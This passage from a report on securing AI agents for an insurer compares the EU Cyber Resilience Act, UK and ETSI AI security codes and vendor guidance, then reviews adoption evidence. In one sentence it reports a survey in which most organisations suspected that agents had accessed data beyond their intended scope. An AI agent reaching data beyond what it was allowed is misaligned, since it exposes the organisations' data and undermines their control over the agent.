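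Another option in the paper is to have a coding agent write a private replacement for a fragile open-source component. The insurer would no longer depend on updates from an outside maintainer, but it would lose the fixes that other users contribute, and its own staff would have to find the flaws in the new code.

### Binding and voluntary rules

Few of these duties are legal obligations. The main exception for suppliers is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based.

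| Document | Status | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Mainly makers of digital products sold in the EU |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators of agents |
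| Anthropic's white paper | A company's advice | Organisations that deploy agents |

As adopted by the EU in 2024, the Act requires makers to ship products with secure default settings, keep an inventory of components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting applies from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

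The Act covers commercial agent software that a customer installs. It generally excludes services that run only on the supplier's servers, unless they are part of a covered product, so it may not cover a hosted model. It places no duty on the insurer as a user of the software. A British insurer may still benefit, because a supplier that must ship safe defaults in the EU has little reason to maintain a weaker version for Britain.

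The UK government published its code in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, built its standard for AI models and systems on the same principles. The insurer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. The contract should also name the defaults the insurer wants, since a general promise to follow the standard would be harder to enforce after a theft.

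### Evidence on cost and adoption

Independent evidence is lacking on what these controls cost or how long they delay a project. Adoption figures come mostly from surveys and from sellers of security products or advice. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* cites a 2026 survey in which more than two-thirds of organisations suspected that agents had accessed data beyond their intended scope. These were suspicions rather than confirmed incidents, and the figure does not show how serious the access was. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* quotes a February news report in which 29% of organisations considered themselves ready to secure the agents they planned to deploy.

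Whitenack, who runs a company that sells controls for agents, guessed that more than 90% of companies using AI do not follow a model like Anthropic's. Resilient Cyber's author, who worked on Zero Trust in US federal agencies, believes that most organisations are still between the two lowest of the four stages in CISA's maturity model, even for human users. He blames old systems, budgets and internal politics more than technology. Both are informed opinions, not measurements, but they make it unlikely that many companies have the Enterprise controls in place for agents.

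During a trial, the insurer can measure how much staff time the checks take. If they stop 20 honest claims a day and a handler needs six minutes to release each one, they take two hours a day. The insurer can then ask the supplier which of those stops a better default would have avoided.
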